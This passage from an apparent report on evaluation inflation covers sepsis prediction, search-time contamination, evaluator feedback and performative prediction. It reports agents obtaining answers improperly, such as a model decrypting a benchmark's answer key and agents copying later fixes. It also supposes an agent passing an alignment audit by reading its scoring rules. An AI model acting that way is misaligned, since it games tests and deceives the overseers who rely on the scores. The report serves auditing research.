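Whether this is criterion contamination depends on how the annotators worked. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct. If seeing a wrong answer made them more likely to label the reasoning unfaithful, the reference contains an error that depends on correctness, and a method that responds to wrong answers will repeat it. But models may also produce more unfaithful reasoning when they get the answer wrong. In that case correctness is real evidence, and a method should get credit for using it. We cannot tell from the annotations which explanation is right.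 Analysing correct and incorrect answers separately removes the influence of correctness whether or not it was spurious, much as controlling for how much supervisors like an employee can remove some real validity.

In a further test without annotators, the researchers collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, then gave the right answer after a hint but didn't mention the hint in its explanation. The step-deletion metric, used as intended, failed here too, with AUCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models, so human bias can't fully explain its failure. However, the comparison explanations all came from problems the models had solved unaided, where a missing step should matter least. The test also doesn't show whether the 69% figure is accurate.

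The documented meaning of a reference can also be wrong. Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so an auditor who relied on it would have reported results for correct answers as results for wrong answers, and vice versa.

### Sepsis warnings and doctors' orders

Hospitals have used an AI to predict sepsis from inputs that included signs that doctors already suspected it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical software company Epic Systems released in 2018, estimated a patient's risk every few minutes from the electronic health record. The record includes vital signs, test results and what staff have done. An order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test often means that a doctor is already worried about sepsis.

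The same orders help define the reference. Under Sepsis-3, a definition researchers often use, a patient has sepsis if they show organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Studies identify a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. The doctor's suspicion can therefore reach the AI through the record, and it also helps decide who counts as a case.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore give its warning before the official onset of sepsis but hours after a doctor would have started antibiotics.

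Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the inflation in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by scoring the model three times with different cut-offs. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
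|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues excluded everything after that order, the model did no better than chance. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the cut-off was the blood culture order alone, and barely fell, to 0.61, when it was the order for fluids. They note that doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. The model's inputs also included antibiotics.

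But an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so losing the orders might account for about 0.06 of that drop. This estimate is crude, because losing the same hours of data may not affect both models equally.

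Removing the orders may not remove the doctors' suspicion either. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that worried staff also measure vital signs more often. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.761 for forecasting sepsis within 12 hours using just the hour of the stay and the number of measurements. Adding the clinical values changed the AUC by only 0.018. Some of that performance comes from the hour of the stay, which need not reflect anyone's judgement.

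Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model receives information that did not yet exist when it made the prediction. Here, the doctor's order is already in the record when the model uses it. The evaluation is misleading only if someone takes the score as evidence that the model can warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. Yang and colleagues also warn that an earlier cut-off changes which patients are compared and how common sepsis is among them, so the fall in AUC cannot directly measure what the doctors contributed.

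### The newer sepsis model

The figure of 0.47 comes from the first version of the model at one hospital. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train or adjust on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first relevant order. Most of the information the newer model relies on seems to be available before doctors place those orders.

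The second version scored 0.80 before the first order at the University of Michigan, where the first version had scored 0.47. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently, and because Wong and colleagues left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases whose patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. But the newer version also did better when they compared both on the same patients. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the older version in August 2025.

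Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits without showing its predictions to staff, so its warnings could not affect what doctors ordered. With Sepsis-3 as the reference, the AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. They conclude that the model's performance did not deteriorate significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75.

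In the lactate result, the cut-off probably changed the mix of patients, as Yang and colleagues warn it can, so the model may not have worsened as much as the AUC suggests. A second score, which reflects how many of the flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, and that score tends to be higher when the condition is more common.

These cut-offs all keep later orders out of the model's input, but the reference still uses doctors' orders to decide who counts as a case. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a patient with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics is not counted as a case. A model that predicts well whom doctors will treat can therefore score well even on predictions made before any order exists, and its score does not measure whether it would catch the patients doctors miss.

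How researchers count predictions can also change the score as much as any of this. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. With the same model and definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest prediction before sepsis and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Kamran and colleagues used the highest prediction in all three of their comparisons, so the counting method cannot explain their results, but it makes comparisons between studies risky.

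### What the comparisons isolate

To measure the inflation directly, a study would keep the AI's outputs fixed and change only the reference. The crowdworker experiment on vaccine conversations did this, but in that experiment the AI had influenced the reference. The available studies of references that share a source with the AI's input all change something else as well.

| Study | What stays the same | What the researchers vary | What else could explain the difference |
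|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The people, the models and the diagnostic score | The transcript that the model reads | The life history covers the symptoms less directly |
| Xiao | The detector | The label | The replies are different too |
| Angdembay and colleagues | The detection methods and the annotations | Whether the answer is right or wrong | Unfaithful reasoning may really be more common with wrong answers, and harder to spot there |
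| Kamran and colleagues | The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis | How late a prediction may be | Earlier predictions have less data, and the mix of patients may change |

Li and colleagues' study comes closest to isolating the inflation because it has a second reference for the same people. The predictions from the diagnostic interview can be compared with both the diagnostic score and the questionnaire, and these comparisons differ almost only in the reference, apart from the extra questionnaire items. Their data therefore support an estimate of the inflation, about 0.2, while the differences found in the other studies have several possible causes.

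There is no reason to expect an inflation of 0.2 elsewhere, because its size depends on how many errors the reference contains and how many of them the AI repeats. In the depression study, the model's input included the person's answers, so it could repeat nearly all the errors in the score. An AI that reads only part of the shared source, or reads it alongside other evidence, may repeat fewer.

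## What happens when an AI finds the reference answer during the audit?

On the ward, the hospital deliberately gave the assistant the wristband score, but a reference can also become an input by accident. Suppose the auditor uses a nurse's ratings as the reference and keeps them in a spreadsheet, which the assistant opens while searching the hospital's files to prepare its reports. Researchers have documented such accidents mainly in capability tests, where an AI agent works on a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

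Finding the answer during the audit has a similar effect to memorising it during training. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training, but the auditor should be able to find the searches and commands that led to the answer in the run's log. Angulo and colleagues call an answer found during the test "acquired" contamination, and treat it as a property of one run of one model with particular tools. The people who publish a test therefore can't rule it out for everyone who uses it. Writing new questions after the model's training doesn't prevent it either, if the model can reach the answers during the test.

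### Test questions on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI first described the problem for agents that search the web. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on public benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In one log, the agent had worked out its own answer but submitted the one in the copy.

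The agents did better on these questions than on the others, but the questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, that drop amounts to roughly half a percentage point of the overall score. The check covered only Hugging Face copies, so it would have missed the same questions on a blog or in a paper.

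Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, separated three kinds of leak.

| Kind of leak | What the agent's search turns up | How the study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Links to a copy of the benchmark or to an exam site | Compares web addresses with a list of known patterns |
| Question context | The question's wording, or the article it came from, without the answer | Measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share |
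| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | Has a language model read the page |

They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. Only explicit answers consistently helped it. In the set from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions. It got 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest. If it would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, the leaked answers raised its overall score by about 2.5 points.

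In the logs for the entrance exam set, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this jump occurs because Wang and colleagues counted a step without any answer as wrong.

They estimate the inflation at up to 4% on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on the whole set, 24.8%, and on the questions for which it found no benchmark links, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its accuracy by at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions with links were easier.

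Leaks can help an AI much more when it has little skill of its own. Researchers often test forecasting models on past events, using a search engine's date filter to hide anything published after the question was asked. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 such questions. For 41% of them, the filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer, for example because someone had updated an old page.

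They then measured the effect with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave away much or all of the answer, so the leaks made a forecaster barely better than a coin toss look skilled. The experiment shows how much leaked answers can improve a score, but not how inflated a typical forecasting test is, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with a revealing page and, in the leaky-page test, gave the model only such pages. They also used the same model to decide which pages leaked, and acknowledge that it may misread a page in the same way when classifying it and when forecasting from it.

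### A model that recognised the test

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, but warned that more capable agents might get past simple protections on a benchmark. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on BrowseComp. The model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). It went looking for the answers rather than coming across a copy while researching a question, so hiding them from ordinary searches was not enough.

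The effect on the score was small. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in a run that used several cooperating agents. When the company blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 unintended solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that model got only five right on the repeat, and its score fell about twice as much, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

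For the runs with a single agent, Anthropic marked the additional flagged solutions as wrong. This avoids repeating the questions, but it assumes that the model could not have answered them without the leak. If the company had treated all 11 of Opus's solutions this way in the larger run, the score would have dropped by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Repeating the questions is fairer, but agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a single repeat can't establish whether the agent would have answered a particular question correctly without the leak.

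### Answers left in the test environment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls this fault *solution contamination*. Hamin and Edelman define it in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as a model accessing information that "improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". CAISI's fuller definition requires the information to go beyond both what the designers intended and what would be available in the situation the test imitates. For instance, a programmer fixing a bug can read the project's history, but not a repair that a colleague will write next month. Some coding tests use old bugs and leave the later repairs within the agent's reach. An agent may not need the internet to find a solution, as CAISI learned when agents found one accidentally left in a configuration file.

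CAISI searched its old logs with an AI tool and had people check the hits. Solution contamination led to success in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The logs came from models that were current in 2025. On Cybench, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were among the more capable models tested, succeeded this way. CAISI separately counts *grader gaming*, in which an agent exploits the scoring program without learning the answer.

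Counting successful cases requires distinguishing an agent that only saw the answer from one that passed because of it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 for this.

| Rating | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign that the agent could reach the answer, or its attempts failed |
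| 1 | The agent could reach something it was not meant to have, but it is unclear whether this would help |
| 2 | The agent could reach forbidden material, such as solution code, but this was not enough to pass |
| 3 | The agent reached the answer and passed as a result |

One log with a rating of 3 comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it read them in the code that draws the graph instead. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the later fix in the project's history and copied it, including the programmer's comments. On a hacking test, an agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. The human reviewer gave this case a 1, unsure whether it was a clear violation or fair use of public information.

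Mohl and colleagues tested whether AI scanners could find such cases by running two scanners on 1,081 logs and having people check 333 of the results. They estimated that the scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the logs that should have been rated 2 or 3, but that only 39% of the logs it flagged should have had those ratings. For the scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated that it caught 42% and that 62% of its flags were correct.

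These figures may be contaminated, because the people who checked the logs could see the scanners' verdicts. In an earlier round, reviewers rated a different set of logs without seeing the verdicts, and the scanners caught 53% and 47% of the cases. But the two rounds covered partly different benchmarks, and the researchers had adjusted the scanners' instructions using the earlier logs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much seeing the verdicts affected the figures.

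A log can also fail to show that the agent had the answer. To create practice cases for the scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some models the solution, told them not to reveal it, and removed that message from the logs. The remaining text rarely showed that the models had been given the solution. Many had done the work without using it, and some had failed with a solution of their own. An auditor who relies on logs therefore needs a complete record of what reached the model, and even that won't show whether the model used the answer.

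### From access to inflation

A leak can inflate a score only if the agent can access the answer, finds it, uses it, and couldn't have gotten it another way. Evidence for one of these conditions doesn't establish the ones that follow.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) examined nine entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. It covered three routes by which answers could leak: training, searches during the test, and the test software. It counted a route as closed only if complete evidence ruled out a leak, and none of the 27 combinations of entry and route met that standard. The search route was open for seven entries and partly open for the other two.

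The audit did not establish that any agent in these entries had retrieved an answer. It confirmed leaks in four entries, all through the test software. Many of the logs that could have settled the question were missing, so the lack of confirmed retrieval is only weak evidence that the agents did not retrieve answers. In a separate check of 20 coding tasks, the researchers ran 40 web searches. Seven led directly to the reference solution and 23 led part of the way, but these searches only show what an agent could have found.

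The researchers also checked the scores for contamination. They asked GPT-4.1 to name the file that needed repair, without tools, so that only memory could help. They paired the benchmark's tasks with similar tasks from the same projects and discarded nearly half of the pairs because the text of at least one task named the file. In the remaining pairs, the model's three guesses included the right file for 71% of the benchmark's tasks and 61% of the similar ones. The ten-point gap might be a sign of contamination, but its 95% interval runs from −3 to 23 points, and the benchmark's tasks may also be more clearly written.

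Even an agent that finds many answers may gain little from them. In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so all of its searching, legitimate or not, added only two percentage points. The weak forecaster, by contrast, owed almost all of its apparent skill to the leak. Both results agree with the statistical model of the ward, in which an AI with little insight of its own can gain the most from a shared reference.

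A rating of 3 on Mohl and colleagues' scale doesn't show whether the leak inflated the score either, because it describes only how the agent passed on that attempt. Eight of Claude Opus 4.6's 11 unintended solutions were to questions that it could also answer with the leaks removed. To estimate inflation, an auditor has to block the leak, repeat the affected questions and compare the scores, as Han and colleagues and Anthropic did.

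### Audits of faithfulness and alignment

All of these tests measured capability, in fields such as medicine, coding, hacking and forecasting. They show that agents sometimes find a reference answer nobody meant to give them, and that this can raise their scores. They don't measure how often this happens in audits of faithfulness or alignment, or how much it inflates the results.

These rates are unlikely to carry over to a hospital ward. Popular benchmarks are easy to find because people have copied them widely online. A nurse's ratings of this week's patients are not on the web, but they may be in the same records system the assistant reads every day. The risk on the ward depends on who can open which files, which a rate of 0.3% on hacking challenges doesn't measure.

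The consequences could also be worse. Unlike a medical exam's answer key, the nurse's ratings contain many errors, so an assistant that copied them would get full marks while misleading the other nurses. An agent that found the auditor's record of planted cues could pass an audit of its explanations just by reading that record. If an agent found the scoring rules for an alignment audit, it could behave as they require until the audit ended.

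The same precautions should still work. The auditor can keep her spreadsheet where the assistant can't reach it and check the logs for attempts to open it. If the assistant did open the file, she can remove it and have the assistant reassess the same patients from the same conversations. She doesn't need to know how distressed the patients are to see whether the reports move away from the nurse's ratings. Putting a few wrong values in the file would be a sharper test, since the assistant could not arrive at them honestly.

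## What happens when audit results and AI outputs influence each other?

An auditor who keeps the nurse's ratings where the assistant can't open them may still pass them on through her results. Suppose she tells the developer how well each new version of the assistant agrees with the ratings, and the developer keeps whatever changes raise the score. After enough rounds, the assistant will reproduce some of the nurse's mistakes. If the nurse or the patients read the assistant's reports, their later ratings may also move towards those reports.

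### Agents that consult the evaluator

Feedback can reach an AI within a single task. A code-repair agent typically writes several candidate repairs for a software bug and submits one. An evaluator, such as a set of tests or a language model acting as judge, then scores the submission. Some agents also use the evaluator's output when choosing which candidate to submit.

Using an evaluator's verdict both to choose an answer and to score it inflates the score, even if the evaluator is right on average. Suppose an agent has three equally good repairs, and the evaluator's verdict on each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The agent submits the repair with the highest verdict. The largest of three such errors averages +0.85, so if the same verdict serves as the final score, the repair looks 0.85 points better than it is, on average. A different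 evaluator with unrelated errors would not inflate the score this way, so replacing the evaluator should change the rankings of agents that use its verdicts to choose more than the rankings of agents that don't.

In *AuditRepairBench*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 60 code-repair agents. When they replaced only the evaluator, the median agent moved 3.1 places in the ranking, and changes to the top three involved seven agents. They then reran those seven with the evaluator's output blanked out while each agent chose a repair, but the final evaluator still scored the submissions as before.

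| Agent | Evaluator output it used when choosing | Reduction in rank shift under blinding (places) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent v2.1 | The judge's written reasons | 3.8 |
| OpenHands v0.9 | The verdict | 4.5 |
| Aider v0.6 | Scores for ranking the candidates | 3.2 |
| AutoCodeRover v1 | Earlier scores stored in memory | 4.1 |
| SWE-agent v3.0 | None | 0.8 |
| MultiAgentDebate v2 | None | 0.6 |
| RepairBot v1.1 | None | 1.1 |

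The clean separation between the two groups is partly a result of how they were defined. Hu and colleagues counted an agent as coupled to the evaluator only if blinding reduced its shift by more than three places. It is more informative that no agent's reduction fell between 1.1 and 3.2 places, though there were only seven agents. They also traced the evaluator's output through the agents' code, which gives some separate support for the classification.

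In a further test, they patched six agents by blocking the particular channel they had identified in each, using 18 to 41 lines of code. They report that this cut the shift in rank by 62% on average, although the six before-and-after figures they publish average 64%. The share of bugs the agents fixed fell by less than one percentage point. Blocking a randomly chosen channel cut the shift by only 7%, but that figure comes from a single agent. In another agent they blocked every channel, which cut the shift by 44% and the share of bugs fixed by 5.1 points. Evaluator output can evidently help an agent choose a better repair, just as the wristband score helped the assistant that averaged it with the conversation. (Some of the lost 5.1 points may have been inflation, since a set of tests decides which bugs count as fixed.)

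A shift in rank shows how much an agent's position depends on the choice of evaluator, but not how far the agent's score exceeded the real quality of its repairs. The main results cover only the 20 agents for which the researchers could observe at least 80% of the inputs to the choosing step, which excludes most closed commercial agents and most agents that work through a graphical interface. Hu and colleagues say their method does not certify the underlying mechanism, and describe its ability to predict future shifts in rank as weak to moderate.

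Blocking the known channels may also not be enough. Two outside groups of annotators searched for other ways evaluator output could influence an agent's choice and found three that the researchers had not planned for. In one, the list of candidates had already been filtered using the evaluator's thresholds, so the evaluator influenced the choice even if the agent never read a verdict.

### Three metrics in an automated research loop

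In an automated research loop, feedback accumulates over hundreds of rounds. A language model proposes a change to the code that trains or runs another model, a program executes the new code, and the loop keeps the change if a test score improves. He, Zhang and colleagues ran such loops for 300 rounds on four tasks and measured progress with three metrics (*Beneath the Diff*, September 2026).

| Metric | What reads it | Tests used when the task was to improve a model's reasoning |
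|---|---|---|
| In-loop | The loop, every round, to keep or reject a change | School maths problems |
| Audit | A gate, every ten rounds | Science questions and harder maths problems |
| Blind | Nothing, until a single evaluation after the run | A different set of maths word problems |

They define the *faithfulness gap* as the in-loop gain minus the audited gain, where each gain is the improvement over the starting code. "Faithfulness" has yet another meaning here: an improvement in the score the loop optimises carries over to other tests of the same ability. They also calculate the ratio of the audited gain to the in-loop gain, which is 1 if the whole improvement carries over. When the task was to train a small language model, an ordinary loop reduced the model's prediction error by 0.142 on the in-loop metric and 0.058 on the audit metric, so the gap was 0.084 and the ratio was 0.41.

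Across the four tasks, the ordinary loop's ratio averaged 0.44 on the audit metric and 0.41 on the blind metric, so more than half of the apparent improvement did not carry over. More feedback lowered the ratio. On one task, it was 0.46 after 300 rounds and 0.31 in one run of 1,000 rounds. The accepted changes also became repetitive. By round 200 of the language-model task, 74% of them adjusted the optimiser or the learning rate, often by tiny amounts that improved only the in-loop score.

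A ratio below 1 might only mean that the tests measure somewhat different abilities. He and colleagues checked this with 12 changes taken from published training recipes, which had an average ratio of 0.93, and eight changes designed to exploit the in-loop test, which averaged 0.11. They also ran a loop that drew its changes at random from a fixed list, with a ratio between 0.74 and 0.81. Most of a real improvement therefore carries over between the tests.

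Comparison with the random loop also shows that the ordinary loop gained little from its feedback. On the language-model task, the random loop had an in-loop gain of 0.073 and a ratio of 0.78, so its audited gain was about 0.057. The ordinary loop had almost twice the in-loop gain, but its audited gain was only 0.058. On the other three tasks, the ordinary loop beat the random loop by less than one percentage point on the audit metric, although it had appeared to lead by four to six points.

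He and colleagues then made three additions to the loop. The new version favours rarely tried kinds of change and rejects proposals that resemble recent ones, and a gate restores an earlier version of the code if the faithfulness gap grows too large. The ratio rose to 0.79 on the audit metric and 0.74 on the blind metric, and the in-loop gain shrank by less than 2%.

The language model in this loop never receives an audit score. When the gate restores an earlier version, which happened 2.7 times per run on average, the model receives a standard notice without any numbers. He and colleagues still call the audit metric a "validation signal" rather than a fully held-out test, because the gate's decisions affect which code survives. If a version happens to suit the audit questions, the gate is more likely to accept it, and part of the audited gain will be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore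 use the blind metric for their headline results.

The gate seems to have leaked very little. The three methods that used the audit metric had ratios 0.05 lower on the blind metric than on the audit metric, but the four that never used it also dropped by 0.03 or 0.04. In both groups, the drop was between 6% and 8% of the audited ratio. He and colleagues attribute it to peculiarities of the tests, which fits these figures. A leak that changed the ratio by about 0.01 would be hard to detect with three to five runs per task. The experiments used small models, and the blind tests are public benchmarks that may share biases with the in-loop ones.

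### A limit on inflation from feedback

Learning theory gives an upper limit on how much a score can rise through this kind of feedback. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

expected inflation ≤ √(2σ²I / n)

Inflation here means the difference between a system's average score on the reference cases that influenced it and its average score on new cases from the same source. The symbols have the following meanings:

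- n is the number of reference cases, which must be independent draws from that source.
- I is the *mutual information* between those cases and the finished system, or how much someone could learn about the particular cases by examining the system. The unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 nats.
- σ reflects how much the score on a single case can vary. If scores lie between a and b, σ = (b − a)/2 is always large enough, so σ is ½ when each answer is simply right or wrong.

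"Expected" refers to the average over all the sets of cases the auditor might have drawn, so the inflation in any one audit can exceed the limit.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 cases with right-or-wrong answers. A developer builds 100 versions of a system without seeing the cases, has the auditor score them all, and releases the best. The choice among 100 versions can carry at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats of information about the cases, so the inflation is at most √(2 × ¼ × 4.6 / 1,000) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

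The limit rises steeply if the developer learns something after each version and uses it to build the next, because the information accumulates across rounds.

| What the developer learns | Information, at most | Inflation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 finished versions scored best | 4.6 nats | 4.8 points |
| Whether each of 100 successive versions passed a set mark | 69 nats | 19 points |
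| The exact score of each of 100 successive versions | 691 nats | 59 points |

These are upper limits, and actual inflation can be far lower. The gate in He and colleagues' loop made 30 yes-or-no decisions per run, which could carry up to 21 nats of information. With 500 test cases, the formula would allow 14 points of inflation, but their results suggest that almost none occurred.

A developer can reduce I by limiting what the system absorbs from the data, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) mentions adding noise during training as one way to do this. Auditors can also limit what they reveal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a *reusable holdout* for this purpose in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A holdout is a set of cases that analysts put aside to check their results, and it loses its value if they check repeatedly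 and let each answer guide the next attempt. With the reusable holdout, analysts work on separate training data and can only query the holdout through a program. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout, the program only confirms that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

The number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but only if most of the analyst's results pass the check. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of failures the program can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

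Neither the formula nor the reusable holdout protects against errors that the reference would repeat on new cases. The assistant that divides the wristband score by ten follows a rule fixed before any of the patients arrived. The rule contains no information about those patients, so I and the limit on inflation are both zero. That limit is correct for inflation as the formula defines it, because the assistant would agree just as well with the wristbands of next week's patients. But the assistant would be just as wrong about their distress. Similarly, if the nurse always underrates quiet patients, the assistant could learn to do the same from feedback based on her ratings, and this would not be inflation under the formula.

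### People who review an AI's profile of them

An AI's output can also change the reference, as when supervisors who know an employee's test score adjust their rating of that employee. This is hard to avoid when the AI describes a person's character or feelings, because the obvious person to check the description is the person described, and their answer is no longer independent of the description once they have read it.

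In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (March 2026), Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues observed 20 people doing such a check. ASPECT profiles how someone communicates at work so that an AI agent can write on their behalf. A language model read 90 days of each participant's chats and meeting transcripts and rated the person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot". The participants rated themselves on the same statements before they saw the profile. They then reviewed the profile one trait at a time, with both sets of ratings side by side, quotations from their conversations and the model's reasons for each rating.

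Before the review, the two ratings of a statement differed by 1.39 points on average. The researchers classified what happened in 411 reviews of individual traits.

| Outcome of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant agreed with the AI from the start | 141 |
| The participant rejected the AI's rating | 142 |
| The participant chose a middle ground | 42 |
| The participant adopted the AI's rating | 31 |
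| No clear decision | 55 |

When participants disagreed with the AI and reached a clear decision, they moved towards its rating in 73 of 215 cases, or about a third. Shang and colleagues describe the counts as approximate, and elsewhere in the paper they report 99 middle-ground cases instead of 42, so the true share may be higher.

Some of this movement looks like the correction of real mistakes. One participant read examples of tense exchanges, remembered feeling uneasy at the time, and admitted having underestimated it. Another concluded from the transcripts that they talked more than they had thought. Participants also noticed that the AI had taken a sarcastic remark for sentimentality, treated a project manager's professional attention to risk as personal worry, and attributed other people's comments to the host of a meeting. They caught these errors and rejected the AI's rating twice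 as often as they moved towards it, so they were not deferring to it automatically.

Other details suggest that participants probably deferred to the AI to some extent. The screen marked differences of two or more points in red and displayed a percentage of agreement, which may have made disagreement look like something to fix. The model had also chosen which quotations to show. After seeing examples of their own well-structured messages, one participant decided that they had been "a little harsh" on themselves. They may have corrected an error in their self-rating, or they may have adopted an error from the AI, which rated people's communication as more structured than they did by an average of 1.39 points. Shang and colleagues consider the AI biased towards flattering ratings on such traits.

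The study can't separate these explanations because every participant saw the AI's actual ratings. A comparison group could have read the same quotations without ratings, or with ratings the researchers had deliberately changed. If people moved just as readily towards the changed ratings, they would be deferring to the AI. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers, the AI's suggestions had a large effect on the labels, but those workers were judging other people's conversations, and people may be harder to sway about themselves.

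Shang and colleagues argue that the agreement they measured before the review is a lower bound, since the review showed that some of the differences came from participants' own mistakes. This would follow if participants were mostly correcting mistakes when they changed their ratings. If they were often deferring to the AI, agreement after the review would overstate how well it had understood them. The original self-ratings are the safer reference for scoring the AI, even if the revised ones are more accurate. The revised ratings may still be better for instructing an agent that writes in someone's name.

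The review may also have influenced the second part of the study. Participants ranked three replies to each of ten imagined workplace situations, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The reply based on the AI's profile came first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for a generic reply and 25% for one based on the participant's self-ratings. Hiding the source of each reply prevented open favouritism, but participants had just read the AI's account of their communication style, and the profile-based replies drew on the same evidence. Some participants may have recognised the AI's description of them in those replies, rather than their own style.

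### Predictions that help to produce their outcome

In the ASPECT study, the AI could change how people described themselves, but their past conversations stayed the same. An AI in everyday use can change the thing it predicts. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, and Springer Nature Communities' *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* applies the idea to AI systems that infer mental states. Suppose a system infers from someone's language that they are anxious, then changes the questions it asks and the advice it gives. If the person later reports anxiety, the system may have detected it early, caused it, or taught the person to call an existing feeling anxiety.

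The essay's main example is a system that predicts social withdrawal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it flags 100 people, 60 of whom would withdraw without intervention. If the system offers help that keeps half of those 60 from withdrawing, only 30 people withdraw, and the prediction appears to be right 30% of the time. If it instead steers all 100 away from unfamiliar activities, and half of the other 40 withdraw as a result, the prediction appears to be right 80% of the time. The original prediction was equally good in both cases, but the system scores higher when it does harm.

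The model of the ward gives the same result for correlations. Let the assistant's report be A = T + U, as before, and suppose that acting on the report changes the patient's distress by b × A. A nurse who has not seen the report then records the patient's new distress with an error of her own, N, which has variance 1 and is unrelated to the rest. Her record is R = T + bA + N, and

Cov(A, R) = Cov(A, T) + b × Var(A)

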